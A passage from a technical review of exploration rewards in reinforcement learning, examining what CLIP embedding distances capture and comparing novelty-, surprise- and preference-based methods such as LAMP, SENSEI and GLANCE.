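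## What distance between CLIP embeddings does and does not measure

The argument for CLIP novelty starts from the premise that distance between embeddings tracks differences in meaning. The experiments in grid worlds and simulated houses give little direct evidence on whether this is true, because they tested a reward by how fast the agent learned. Gupta and colleagues made one small check of what CLIP picks up in a grid world, and vision researchers have measured CLIP's weaknesses on other kinds of images.

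### A caption test on one grid image

Gupta and colleagues gave CLIP one MiniGrid image and pairs of captions. Each caption described the whole scene (a red triangle, a yellow key, squares of several colours and so on), and the captions in a pair differed in one detail. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores.

| Detail | Caption that scored higher | Other caption | Scores | Gap in similarity |
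|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | blue squares | green squares | 79% and 20% | 0.014 |
| Position of the key | top left yellow key | yellow key | 57% and 43% | 0.003 |
| Count | two blue squares | three blue squares | 62% and 38% | 0.005 |
| Small marks | yellow squares with a circle and a dash | yellow squares both with a circle | 87% and 13% | 0.019 |

The percentages are relative. They share out 100% among the proposed captions, so one caption can score high even if all of them describe the image badly. The underlying gaps are small. If two captions have similarities $s_1$ and $s_2$ with the image and receive the shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

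$$s_1 - s_2 = \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

The last column assumes $t = 100$, the highest value that CLIP's training allowed.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that CLIP clearly distinguishes colours, counts and positions. Their position test can't show that it distinguishes positions, because both captions are true. One says the key is in the top left and the other says only that it is a yellow key, so CLIP may have scored the first higher because it is more detailed. A better test would compare a caption saying "top left" with one saying "bottom right". The count test pairs a true caption with a false one, but it uses only one image, so CLIP might score "two" above "three" for any image.

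The small marks gave the clearest result, and they matter for the task because a circle means a door is unlocked and a dash means it is locked. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP does not recognize a square as a door, but they argue that distinguishing shapes is enough for a reward meant to encourage variety.

However, the test compares an image with texts, while FoMoRL's reward compares two images. A more direct check would be to embed two grids that differ only in one colour, count or position, and measure whether their embeddings are further apart than those of the views before and after a turn.

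### Information in an embedding and its share of the distance

Caption tests can understate how useful CLIP is for exploration rewards. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP could match images of several objects to the correct caption, such as "orange square and blue triangle", rather than the same caption with the colours swapped. On three sets of computer-generated images, it was right 50 to 56% of the time, close to guessing.

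On images of two coloured shapes, a linear probe (a simple classifier like those of Khandelwal and colleagues) trained on the frozen CLIP embeddings named the colour of a given object correctly 96% of the time, with eight colours to choose from. The image embedding therefore contains the link between colour and object, but comparing it with text embeddings does not pick up that link. A probe still reached 66% on embeddings from a control encoder, which was trained only to recognise which colours and shapes were present, without linking them. CLIP did much better than the control, but the control's score shows that a high score alone is weak evidence of linking.

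The probes' accuracy fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% in scenes with many. In another test, a classifier had to spot a single red sphere among red cubes and green spheres, and it was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects.

A property that a probe can read may still count for little in the distance between two embeddings. A probe can pick out one faint direction and ignore the rest, whereas a distance adds up all directions according to their size. Suppose that opening a door shifts the embedding by 0.05 in one direction, and that stepping forward shifts it by 0.40 in another, at right angles to it. A probe could recognise the open door every time. But the step alone covers a distance of 0.40, and the step together with the door covers

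$$\sqrt{0.40^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.403$$

so the door would add less than 1% to FoMoRL's reward. In a crowded room, an agent that swaps the colours of two objects might earn similarly little.

Some of CLIP's best-known weaknesses concern text and don't affect an image-only reward. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews several of them. In the Winoground benchmark, two captions use the same words in a different order, and models like CLIP match them to the right images only slightly more often than chance. These models also handle negation unreliably. *BindCLIP* (2026) explains that swapping two attributes in a caption leaves the set of words unchanged, so the caption's overall similarity to the image barely changes.

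According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), CLIP's text encoder keeps 98% of the signal about colour in a sentence but only 52% of the signal about spatial relations, and a wider text encoder does no better. This is a risk for agents that store embedded captions in memory and for rewards based on matching a description, but not for FoMoRL or the image version of LSE-NGU, which never embed a sentence. An agent with a caption memory might earn little for moving a duck from the left of a bed to the right. This weakness probably mattered little in Playroom, where the captions mostly listed objects.

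### Position and number

An image embedding can lose the difference between left and right. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten encoders, including several versions of CLIP and three sizes of SigLIP 2. Given a caption about left or right, each encoder had to rank a photograph of two objects against its mirror image. The encoders were right 47 to 51% of the time, which is about chance. A probe on the image embeddings told left from right with 65 to 94% accuracy on these tidy photographs, but was close to chance on cluttered ones.

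Mostajabdaveh and Zhou then pasted pairs of objects onto a plain background, so that only the arrangement varied. Probes distinguished objects placed side by side from objects placed one above the other almost perfectly, but for nine of the ten encoders they could not identify which object was on which side. This information is lost late in the encoder, which first computes features for each patch of the image and then pools them into one embedding. A simple rule applied to the patch features identified the correct one of four arrangements in 81 to 99% of cases.

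An agent that swaps a cup and a plate on a table won't reliably earn a reward, even though people would describe the two arrangements differently. A failed probe shows only that no rule learned from some pairs of objects carries over to others. The embedding may still shift when objects are rearranged, which would make the reward erratic rather than zero.

An embedding's failure to capture a difference is sometimes useful. When FoMoRL's reward module is given the whole grid, an embedding that barely changes with the agent's position would give even less reward for walking around, and a change in a door's appearance may stand out more.

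Newer encoders have improved the patch features more than the pooled embedding. *Readout Blindness* (2026) estimated the positions of objects in photographs from localised features. The estimates contradicted the true arrangement in 147 cases with CLIP and in 36 with SigLIP 2. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also got their best results from SigLIP 2's patch features, but its pooled embedding distinguished left from right no better than CLIP's. They also trained 24 CLIP models from scratch with different shares of captions about spatial relations, and caption-matching accuracy stayed at chance even when every caption stated a true relation.

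Their own remedy stores two extra vectors beside the embedding. The horizontal one is

$$X = \nu\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j\, p_j\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the feature of patch $j$, $x_j$ is its horizontal position from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and $\nu$ scales the result to length 1. An object that moves from the left half to the right half changes the sign of its contribution. The vertical vector works the same way. In a search through 118,287 photographs, the two vectors raised the accuracy on left and right from about 52% to between 81 and 96%.

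An agent's episodic memory could also store these vectors. But when the agent turns its head, everything in view shifts sideways, so the vectors would also make an ordinary turn look more novel. A photo search engine doesn't have this problem, but in exploration, a measure that is more sensitive to arrangement is likely to be more sensitive to viewpoint too.

CLIP is also weak at counting. In its review of earlier work, *CountVideoBench* (2026) reports that CLIP fails to match images to "a photo of N objects" even for small numbers, and that its answers cluster around a few common values. The usual explanation is that internet captions provide almost no training on numbers. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) instead attributes counting failures to the way models use visual features that do contain the count. As with colours, a count that a probe can read may still contribute little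 to the distance between embeddings. An agent might therefore receive almost no intrinsic reward for picking up the second of three keys, as presumably happened with NGU's own embedding in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A newer encoder is not necessarily a better choice for the reward. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) altered the object, colour or number in captions and recorded how often each encoder still scored the true caption higher. For the strongest alterations, one of OpenAI's CLIP models did so 96% of the time and a small SigLIP 2 model only 12%. Guessing would give 50%, so the 12% suggests that the SigLIP 2 model systematically scored the altered captions higher, possibly because of how the test built or scored them. A replacement for CLIP is worth at least testing on images from the environment first.

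### Differences that should earn nothing

Embeddings also change for reasons that no caption would mention. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) shows that the similarity between two images' embeddings depends partly on their JPEG compression and on the camera model. A simulator renders every frame the same way, so this can't have affected the experiments of 2022. But a robot could earn some reward whenever its video link changed the compression or it switched cameras.

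The effects of viewpoint and lighting are harder to avoid, as the *MARVL* plots and the changing daylight in City suggest. An agent that returns to a familiar place in the evening may receive some reward just because the light has changed.

Even the kind of object in an image does not fully determine the distance. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that in both SigLIP and SigLIP 2, many pairs of images from one class are less similar than some pairs from different classes. Two images of cats can therefore lie further apart than an image of a cat and one of a dog. Other researchers had attributed this overlap to a training loss that never compares images with one another. SigLIP 2's training includes such a comparison, but the overlap remained, so the lack of one is probably not the cause.

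The study found no sign that the pattern of similarities harms tasks that compare images. *IsoCLIP* (2026), by contrast, describes CLIP's image-to-image similarities as sub-optimal and corrects them without further training. Exploration may be more sensitive to the overlap than classification is, because a classifier can learn to weight the useful features, while the intrinsic reward uses the raw distance at every step. An agent that has seen one cat could therefore receive a larger reward for seeing a second cat than for seeing its first dog.

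### Images unlike the training data

The studies of CLIP's weaknesses used photographs or realistic renderings, which resemble its training data more than most games do. A frozen encoder might do worse on images unlike its training data. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this for encoders that supply the agent's own visual input, comparing CLIP, DINOv2 and others with features learned from scratch on ten simulated control tasks. The learned features were usually as good or better, and they held up better when the colours and shapes in the scene changed.

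This evidence is indirect, because controlling a robot arm requires exact positions, while a novelty reward can work with less precise information. Even agents in the study that used encoders trained on images from the tasks did not learn faster than agents that learned their features from scratch, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation.

PreND tests whether pretraining on images that match the environment improves a novelty reward, by putting RND's random network on top of one pretrained on Atari games. Davoodabadi and colleagues argue that a purely random network may place similar frames far apart and different ones close together. They support this with a correlation of only 0.39 between the difference in two frames' RND rewards and the distance between the frames. But a low correlation is not necessarily a fault, because a novelty reward should depend on familiarity, and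 two very different frames that the agent has seen equally often should earn the same reward.

The PreND experiments used two games, *Boxing* and *Riverraid*, with two runs of each. PreND ended with the highest score in both, ahead of ordinary RND and a version of RND whose predictor learned at a hundredth of the usual rate. Slowing the predictor alone improved on RND because it kept the reward from collapsing early in training. PreND also uses a different network architecture from RND, so the pretrained features may not account for the whole gain.

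Both games award points often, so they are easy to explore, and four runs is a small sample. The result gives modest support to features trained on the right kind of images. It is not direct evidence about general encoders, because Davoodabadi and colleagues did not test CLIP and mention it only as an option for real-world tasks. The result is consistent with Tam and colleagues' expectation that Atari games would need an adapted encoder.

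### New dialogue in a familiar text box

The choice of encoder determines which changes count as new, which is easy to see in a game with a lot of text. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests from ten Game Boy games. In one method they tried, an agent explores for novelty alone, and a vision-language model then writes a guide to the game from the clips with the highest reward.

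The reward uses a random projection instead of a trained encoder. The system cuts each frame into 360 patches, reduces each patch to two numbers with fixed random weights, and joins these into an embedding $z$ of 720 numbers. The agent earns

$$r_{\text{obs}} = 1 - \max_i \cos(z, z_i)$$

where the $z_i$ are the embeddings of earlier frames. Only the most similar earlier frame matters.

In such an embedding, the effect of a change depends mostly on how much of the screen it covers. A new line of dialogue in a familiar text box alters few patches, so the frame counts as a near-duplicate and gets little reward, even though dialogue often explains how the game works. For example, if the altered patches make up 5% of the embedding's squared length and the new text is unrelated to the old, the similarity is 0.95 and the reward is 0.05. Entering a new map can change almost every patch and bring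 a large reward. Agents often settled on a single route to one such moment.

Ashok and colleagues added a separate reward for text. The system cuts the text box into eight vertical strips, and $r_{\text{text}}$ is the share of strips that the agent has not seen before. The total is

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{text}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{obs}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$ and a line that is new in every strip, the reward in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.76. But a person has to mark where text appears in each game, so the designer again decides part of what matters. The guides produced from this exploration raised the average task completion rate only from 40.7% to 41.5%.

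CLIP might do better with dialogue, since Liu and colleagues found that it tends to place images with the same written text close together. It would still have to recognize small, coarse lettering, and that lettering would have to affect the embedding of the whole screen. Ashok and colleagues did not test this.

### Novelty in CLIP space as a stand-in for human judgement

The strongest support for the premise comes from research on artificial life, which studies simulations whose simple rules produce lifelike patterns. Researchers in this field look for open-ended simulations, meaning ones that never stop producing something new. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP to find them. Their method, ASAL, gives a simulation with the rules $\theta$ the score

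$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T' < T} z_T \cdot z_{T'}\right]$$

where $z_T$ is the CLIP embedding of the picture at time $T$. For each moment, the method finds the most similar earlier picture, and it averages these similarities over time. A low score means that the simulation keeps moving away from everything it has shown before. This is the *GameBoyWorlds* reward turned upside down, with CLIP in place of the random projection. No agent is involved, because the search chooses among rules.

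Kumar and colleagues assume that CLIP's representation can substitute for a human observer's. They scored every rule in a family of cellular automata, which are grids of live and dead cells. A rule states, for each number of living neighbours from 0 to 8, whether a dead cell comes to life and whether a live cell survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ rules. They ran each rule for 2,048 steps from 256 random starting grids and computed its score by comparing 32 moments from each run.

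Conway's Game of Life, the best-known rule of this kind and a standard example of open-endedness, ranked in the top 5%. The best-scoring rules made patterns that neither froze nor exploded. This is encouraging for exploration, because a grid of flickering noise shows new pixels at every step, much like the noisy TV. CLIP apparently places such frames close enough together that noise does not get the top scores. Kumar and colleagues plot an example in which a simulation selected for novelty in pixels soon converged in CLIP space, while one selected with CLIP kept moving through it. The comparison favours the second simulation, though, because it was selected in the same space that the plot uses.

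The match with human judgement remains an assumption. Kumar and colleagues report no ratings by people, and the Game of Life is only one well-known rule among the roughly 13,000 in the top 5%. The role of language is also doubtful. In a separate search for varied simulations, they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, which is trained without captions. CLIP's results looked slightly better to them than DINOv2's, and both looked much better than results based on pixels. They conclude that the choice of model matters little. This agrees with the City experiment, where ImageNet features gave a good part of CLIP's gain.

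They also left Lenia and Boids out of the search for open-endedness because early trials suggested that novelty was hard to sustain in them. They left out neural cellular automata, whose rules are small neural networks, because they suspected that such a flexible system might produce no meaningful structure. A search there might find images that are novel by CLIP's measure but meaningless to people, as images made to mislead CLIP can be.

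*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) later applied a version of the score to Lenia, which produces smooth, cell-like shapes. It subtracted the highest similarity from 1, so that larger values mean more novelty, and the average score was about 0.05. A typical frame therefore had a similarity of about 0.95 to the most similar earlier frame, partly because neighbouring frames look alike. When scores are this small, small disturbances matter. If a change in lighting lowered the similarity by 0.01, it would add 0.01 to the score, which is a fifth of the average.

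Baid and colleagues also point out that CLIP encodes one still image at a time, and they suggest trying models that take several frames as input. The FoMoRL reward has the same limit, since a ball rolling towards the agent and a ball rolling away can produce the same image.

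## Novel states and interesting states

Even if CLIP measured differences in meaning perfectly, using it as an exploration reward would still assume that states with new meanings tend to matter for tasks. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot facing a desk. The robot can reach endless new states by moving its arm through the air or hitting the desk at different speeds, without ever touching the objects or the drawer. A person would start with the drawer. Since 2023, several methods have tried to give agents some of this human preference, usually alongside a reward for novelty.

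### Novelty, surprise and interestingness

A state is novel if it is unlike what the agent has seen before, and surprising if it is unlike what the agent predicted. This report calls a state interesting if a model of human preferences rates it as worth reaching. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) observes that many studies treat novelty and surprise as the same thing, although they are very different.

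*Novelty is not surprise*, a study of how people explore, gives the clearest distinction between the two. Novelty depends only on how rarely a state has occurred, while surprise also depends on the previous state and the action, which determine what the agent expected. If an agent opens a familiar door and finds the kitchen where the hall used to be, the state is surprising but not novel, because the agent has seen the kitchen many times. Participants seemed to use novelty to decide where to explore and surprise to adjust how fast they learned.

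*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* treats information gain, or how much an observation improves the agent's model of the world, as a separate quantity. Information gain vanishes with experience, but surprise can persist because some outcomes, such as the flips of a fair coin, remain unpredictable.

Three cases show how the signals come apart:

| What the agent meets | Novelty | Surprise | Interestingness |
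|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar room with new wallpaper | High at first | High at first | Low |
| A familiar locked chest, when the agent has just found the key | Low | Low | High |
| A key, seen for the tenth time in its usual place | Low | Low | As high as the first time |

The wallpaper is a counterexample to the second premise. It covers much of the view and a person would mention it in a caption, so the agent would probably get a CLIP novelty reward for seeing it. The chest and the key still matter when they are no longer new. With a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the agent gets 0.32 for seeing the key a tenth time, even if it has never picked the key up. The chest is a harder case because, if the agent's view doesn't show what the agent is carrying, the chest looks the same with and without the key, and CLIP returns the same embedding.

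Rewarding interestingness has the opposite weakness to rewarding novelty. A preference model whose only input is the current state gives that state the same score on every visit, so the agent has no incentive to leave a high-scoring state.

Some methods look for meaningful states without modelling human preferences. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) trains a model to score how well the current state and action match states that come later in the same episode, and rewards the agent when the match is poor. This is meant to lead the agent to states that are unexpected without being random like the static on a noisy TV. But the reward can't distinguish a drawer from any other part of the scene that leads to states that are hard to predict.

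### LAMP: many instructions and a novelty reward

A long list of things people ask for can substitute for a model of human preferences. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) based a method called LAMP on this idea in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*. They first checked how well vision-language models track progress on a single instruction. The models' scores fluctuated during expert demonstrations instead of rising steadily, so the researchers judged the scores too noisy to serve as the task reward. LAMP uses scores for many instructions, and only for pretraining, before the agent learns any particular task.

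Its encoder is R3M, which learned from Ego4D, a large collection of videos that people filmed from their own point of view, with descriptions of what they were doing. The reward is

$$r^{\text{LAMP}}_t = G\big(F(o_1),\, F(o_t),\, L(x)\big)$$

where $F$ embeds the first image of the episode and the current one, $L$ embeds the instruction $x$, and $G$ scores how well the instruction explains the change between the two images. R3M's training raised this score over the course of a video and made it higher for the right description than for a wrong one. CLIP's similarity, by contrast, compares a text with a single still image.

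A pretraining episode runs as follows:

1. The simulator places random objects on a table in front of a robot arm. In four episodes out of five it also covers the table, walls and floor with textures from the Ego4D videos.
2. The system picks a template such as "Pick up the [NOUN]" and fills in a synonym for one of the objects. ChatGPT wrote the templates and synonyms.
3. The agent acts, with the embedding of the instruction as an extra input.
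4. The system scores every frame with R3M and adds a novelty reward.

The novelty reward comes from Plan2Explore, an earlier exploration method. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in a compressed internal form. Several smaller networks also make this prediction, and the agent earns more where they disagree. This is closer to information gain than to novelty as defined above, since the networks come to agree once they have enough data. The total is

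$$r_t = 0.9\, r^{\text{P2E}}_t + 0.1\, r^{\text{LAMP}}_t$$

If both rewards ran from 0 to 1, a view with new wallpaper could earn 0.9 for novelty without any progress on the instruction, while lifting a familiar mug might earn 0.1 for the instruction and little for novelty. The actual balance depends on the rewards' scales as well as their weights. The wallpaper also stays the same throughout an episode, so much of its novelty does not depend on what the agent does and favours no action over another.

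After pretraining, Adeniji and colleagues trained the agent on tasks from RLBench, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, repeating the training with three random seeds. LAMP learned faster than an agent without pretraining and matched or beat one pretrained with Plan2Explore alone. They also compared LAMP with RND on three tasks. RND did worse than Plan2Explore at picking up a cup and pushing a button, but better at taking the lid off a saucepan, where LAMP beat both. In this second phase, the agents received a hand-written reward that tracked progress using the simulator's true state. The results therefore show that pretraining speeds up later learning, but not that LAMP can find a sparse reward.

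Adeniji and colleagues found that pretraining with only the novelty reward worked about as well as pretraining with only the instruction reward, and that combining the two worked best. This supports a weak version of the second premise, which is that novelty is useful but leaves out something the instructions supply.

One test complicates this by rewarding the agent for matching irrelevant lines from *Hamlet*, such as "How now, Horatio, you tremble and look pale", instead of instructions like "Pick up the mug". Without the novelty reward, an agent pretrained this way learned to pick up a cup about as well as one pretrained on sensible instructions. With the novelty reward, the agent pretrained on *Hamlet* did far worse. Adeniji and colleagues suggest that the novelty reward widens exploration and the language reward then has to focus it, which only relevant instructions can do. But the similar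 results without the novelty reward suggest that the language reward alone helped for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the words. The comparison covers only one task, so neither conclusion is firm.

They also replaced R3M with CLIP, using a reward that compares two changes:

$$r_t = \big(F(o_t) - F(o_1)\big)\cdot\big(L(x) - L(x_0)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ describes the opposite action, for instance "close microwave" when $x$ is "open microwave". On the cup task, CLIP did reasonably well, but R3M was more consistent. This method uses CLIP to match descriptions and Plan2Explore to measure novelty.

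### SENSEI: a learned model of what is interesting

LAMP needs a person or a chatbot to list tasks that might be worth doing. Three systems from 2023 took judgements of what is interesting more directly from language models. ELLM had a language model suggest goals that made sense in the agent's current situation, and OMNI used one to choose tasks that were both learnable and interesting. Motif trained a reward on a language model's preferences between pairs of captioned game events. All three needed some text description of the environment or ready-made high-level actions.

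SENSEI extends Motif from captions to images. It has six steps:

1. An agent explores with Plan2Explore and records what it sees.
2. GPT-4 looks at pairs of these images and answers which is more interesting. It may also answer "both" or that it can't tell.
3. A small network $R$ learns to give each image a score that agrees with the answers.
4. A new agent explores the environment and receives the score of each image as a reward.
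5. The agent's world model learns to predict this reward, so the agent can also judge situations it has only imagined.
6. The agent switches between seeking interesting states and seeking uncertain ones.

In step 3, such training usually turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(o_1 \text{ preferred to } o_2) = \frac{e^{R(o_1)}}{e^{R(o_1)} + e^{R(o_2)}}$$

If two images' scores differ by 2, the network predicts an 88% chance that GPT-4 will choose the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 is not used after that.

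For step 6, eight networks predict the world model's next internal state, and their disagreement $r^{\text{dis}}$ measures uncertainty. With $\hat r^{\text{sem}}$ for the predicted interest and the settings for one of the MiniHack tasks, the exploration reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t + 0.1\, r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{if } \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t \text{ is below its 90th percentile} \\ 0.3\, \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t + r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

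In a dull place the agent mostly looks for something interesting. Once it finds something interesting, it mostly tries actions whose outcomes it can't predict. For example, in an interesting place that scores 0.8, the agent gets a reward of 0.74 if the uncertainty is 0.5, but only 0.26 once the place is familiar and the uncertainty has dropped to 0.02. A familiar place just below the threshold could give a higher reward than that, but the threshold follows the scores of recent experience, so it should fall if the agent lingers there.

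Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI in two MiniHack tasks with ten seeds. In KeyRoom, the agent has to fetch a key in a large room, unlock a smaller room and find the exit. In KeyChest, it has to find a key in a maze of rooms and use it to open a chest. The agent sees only the squares within two steps of it and receives a signal for whether it has picked up an item. The interest score also uses this signal, so it can distinguish reaching the chest with the key from reaching it without the key, even though the chest looks the same. The learned score rose as the agent approached the key, and again when it reached the door or the chest with the key.

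During 500,000 steps of exploration without extrinsic reward, SENSEI picked up keys, opened doors and reached the chest with the key more often than Plan2Explore, and it completed both tasks more often. Sancaktar and colleagues then trained new policies with the extrinsic reward, starting from the world models each method had learned. Policies learned fastest with SENSEI's world model, while starting from Plan2Explore's did not consistently beat starting from scratch. This is fairly direct evidence that uncertain states and useful states can differ. It is weaker evidence about semantic novelty, because Plan2Explore's disagreement comes from features the agent learns itself, and no agent in the comparison used CLIP.

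In KeyRoom, PPO without an exploration phase needed more than 20 million steps to solve the task reliably. Sancaktar and colleagues estimate SENSEI's advantage at about a hundredfold, but this excludes the 500,000 steps of exploration and the 500,000 steps that produced the images for GPT-4. With those included, the advantage is closer to twentyfold.

Robodesk is a simulated desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. Over one million steps and three seeds, SENSEI handled most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore or RND. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the robot's arm, as in the opening example, and this sometimes closed the cabinet or pushed a block off the table. RND moved the arm around the middle of the desk and mostly hit the buttons there.

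The Robodesk prompt listed what GPT-4 should count as interesting, such as holding an object, opening the drawer or stacking things, so Sancaktar and colleagues also tried a version in which GPT-4 first described the scene from one picture and suggested useful behaviours itself. This agent touched the objects about as often as the original agent. They conclude that the method can run without outside knowledge of the environment. However, they chose the image pairs using hand-written rules about which states are interesting, to ensure that the pairs contained a contrast. They expect that a larger number of random pairs would make these rules unnecessary.

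The rules also served as an upper bound. When they replaced GPT-4 in the comparisons, the agent handled objects more often, so GPT-4's errors had reduced how often it did so. The agent's behaviour also depended on the images from the first step. An agent whose interest score came from Plan2Explore's images concentrated on the cabinet and the upright block, the objects that arm-stretching had already moved. A score can't favour a behaviour that never appears in the data. One remedy is to collect new images with SENSEI and repeat the comparisons. According to *sensei icml rebuttal*, a page of additional results, the second round in the game *Pokémon Red* produced a score that, unlike the first, could distinguish a gym, where the player has to win a battle to advance, from an unimportant museum.

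### An agent that stays by the chest

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes earlier work finding that rewards learned from AI preferences were more effective than rewards requested directly from a language model, but could be noisy and encourage unwanted behaviour. In SENSEI, for example, the preferences were reasonable but the agent still behaved wrongly when Sancaktar and colleagues removed the uncertainty reward and rewarded it for interestingness alone.

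In KeyChest, this agent often found the key and carried it to the chest, but then hovered there and opened the chest far less often than the full SENSEI agent did. Standing at the chest with the key is one of the most interesting states in the game, and opening the chest ends both the episode and the reward.

A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to hover is. Suppose the agent reaches the chest after 300 of the 800 steps and receives a reward of 1 for each step there. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying until the end is worth about 99, while opening the chest at once is worth at most about 1. Sancaktar and colleagues describe agents like this as stuck in a local optimum, a solution that is better than its close alternatives but not the best. That description seems to understate the problem in KeyChest, because hovering is the best the agent can do under this reward.

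KeyRoom fits their description better. There the agent often picked up the key but didn't search the room well enough to find the locked door, so it missed the reward from the door's higher interest score. In Robodesk, the agent kept to the buttons, drawer and flat block near the arm's starting position, and largely ignored the cabinet, upright block and ball further away.

The uncertainty reward rewards the agent for opening the chest as long as the networks' predictions of the outcome differ, and the switching rule reduces the reward for standing in a place that is interesting but familiar. The incentive to open the chest fades once the outcome is predictable, but this does little harm in SENSEI because the exploring agent only has to gather varied experience. A separate policy later learns the task from the extrinsic reward.

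Adding the two rewards with fixed weights worked less well than the switching rule. Sancaktar and colleagues tried six pairs of weights in Robodesk, and none did better. With a large weight on interestingness, the agent went back to the drawer, the buttons and the flat block. The switching rule was less sensitive to its settings, and all four that they tried did at least as well as Plan2Explore.

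Assuming that an agent only needs to aim for states that matter thus fails as easily as assuming that novel states matter. The reward guided the agent to the chest but gave it no incentive to try anything there.

### GLANCE: paying for surprise

*What You Think is What You See* rewards surprise, in the form of failed predictions, without any model of preference. Its method, GLANCE, uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, as the agent it trains. At each turn the agent writes what it sees, its reasoning and what it expects to see next, and then acts.

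To compare the written expectation with the next image, the system takes the language model's internal state at the end of the prediction. A projector, a small network of two layers, converts this into a predicted image embedding $\hat y$. A slowly changing copy of the agent's own image encoder embeds the actual next view as $y$. With both scaled to length 1, the reward is

$$r^i_t = \beta\,\lVert \hat y_{t+1} - y_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

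The same error is also a training loss for the projector and the agent's image encoder, which creates a problem the study calls curiosity drain. The projector is small and learns quickly, so the error soon drops even if the agent still understands little about the environment.

GLANCE deals with this by resetting the projector. When the error has changed by less than 0.1 between consecutive training steps for 20 or 30 steps in a row, depending on the task, the system gives the projector new random weights and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The error then jumps, so the agent again earns rewards for places it already knows. In the published curves, the success rate rises after each reset. However, the agent's written prediction may be just as good as before, and only its translation into an image embedding may have become worse.

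*What You Think is What You See* tested the method on five tasks: Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target; FrozenLake, a grid with holes to avoid; finding objects in 3D rooms; moving objects with a robot arm; and writing code that reproduces a drawing. It added the curiosity reward to three existing training setups, called dense, sparse and turn-level. The dense setup includes a reward from a language model that checks the agent's descriptions and predictions against the true state. The sparse setup lacks this, and the turn-level setup also gives the same credit to every word in a turn. The numbers are success rates, except for drawing, where they measure similarity to the target.

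| Training set-up | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Robot arm | Drawing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Dense, with GLANCE | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Sparse | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Sparse, with GLANCE | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Turn-level | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
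| Turn-level, with GLANCE | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Li, Hou and colleagues report the average of 0.58 in *GLANCE*, a conference presentation of the same work. The preprint gives 0.55, but the five scores average 0.58.

Most of the gains are small, and the study gives each result as a single number with no measure of spread. The largest gain is for the robot arm in the turn-level set-up, from 0.25 to 0.66. That score averages four skills, and the change comes entirely from placing objects (0 to 1) and stacking them (0 to 0.63). Each skill's score is a multiple of one eighth, so it probably comes from about eight test episodes.

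Curiosity only partly replaced supervision in Sokoban. Removing the language model's feedback on reasoning from the dense set-up lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.63, and GLANCE raised it to 0.67, recovering a quarter of the loss.

Unlike a reward from a frozen encoder, GLANCE's prediction loss also trains the agent's image encoder. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better visual features rather than better exploration. Tests with different values of the reward's weight, $\beta$, give some reason to think the reward itself helps. Values between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, and a very low value did worse even though the loss presumably still trained the encoder. A value of 0.5 also did worse, because the agent got distracted.

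The experiments also leave out the hardest case for a reward based on surprise. FrozenLake can make the player slip in random directions, but the experiments ran with slipping turned off. With it on, the ice might have worked like a noisy TV.

### The price of more than novelty

A CLIP novelty reward needs images and a frozen encoder, plus a visit count in FoMoRL's case. The other methods need more:

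| | CLIP novelty | LAMP | SENSEI | GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | Instruction templates and synonyms | A prompt for comparing images | A prompt that asks for predictions |
| Annotation | None | None | 100,000 to 200,000 compared pairs | None for the curiosity reward |
| Data collected beforehand | None | None | 500,000 to 1 million steps | None |
| Model behind the reward | CLIP's image encoder | R3M's encoders and scoring network | GPT-4 beforehand, then a small network | The agent itself, with a projector and a second image encoder |

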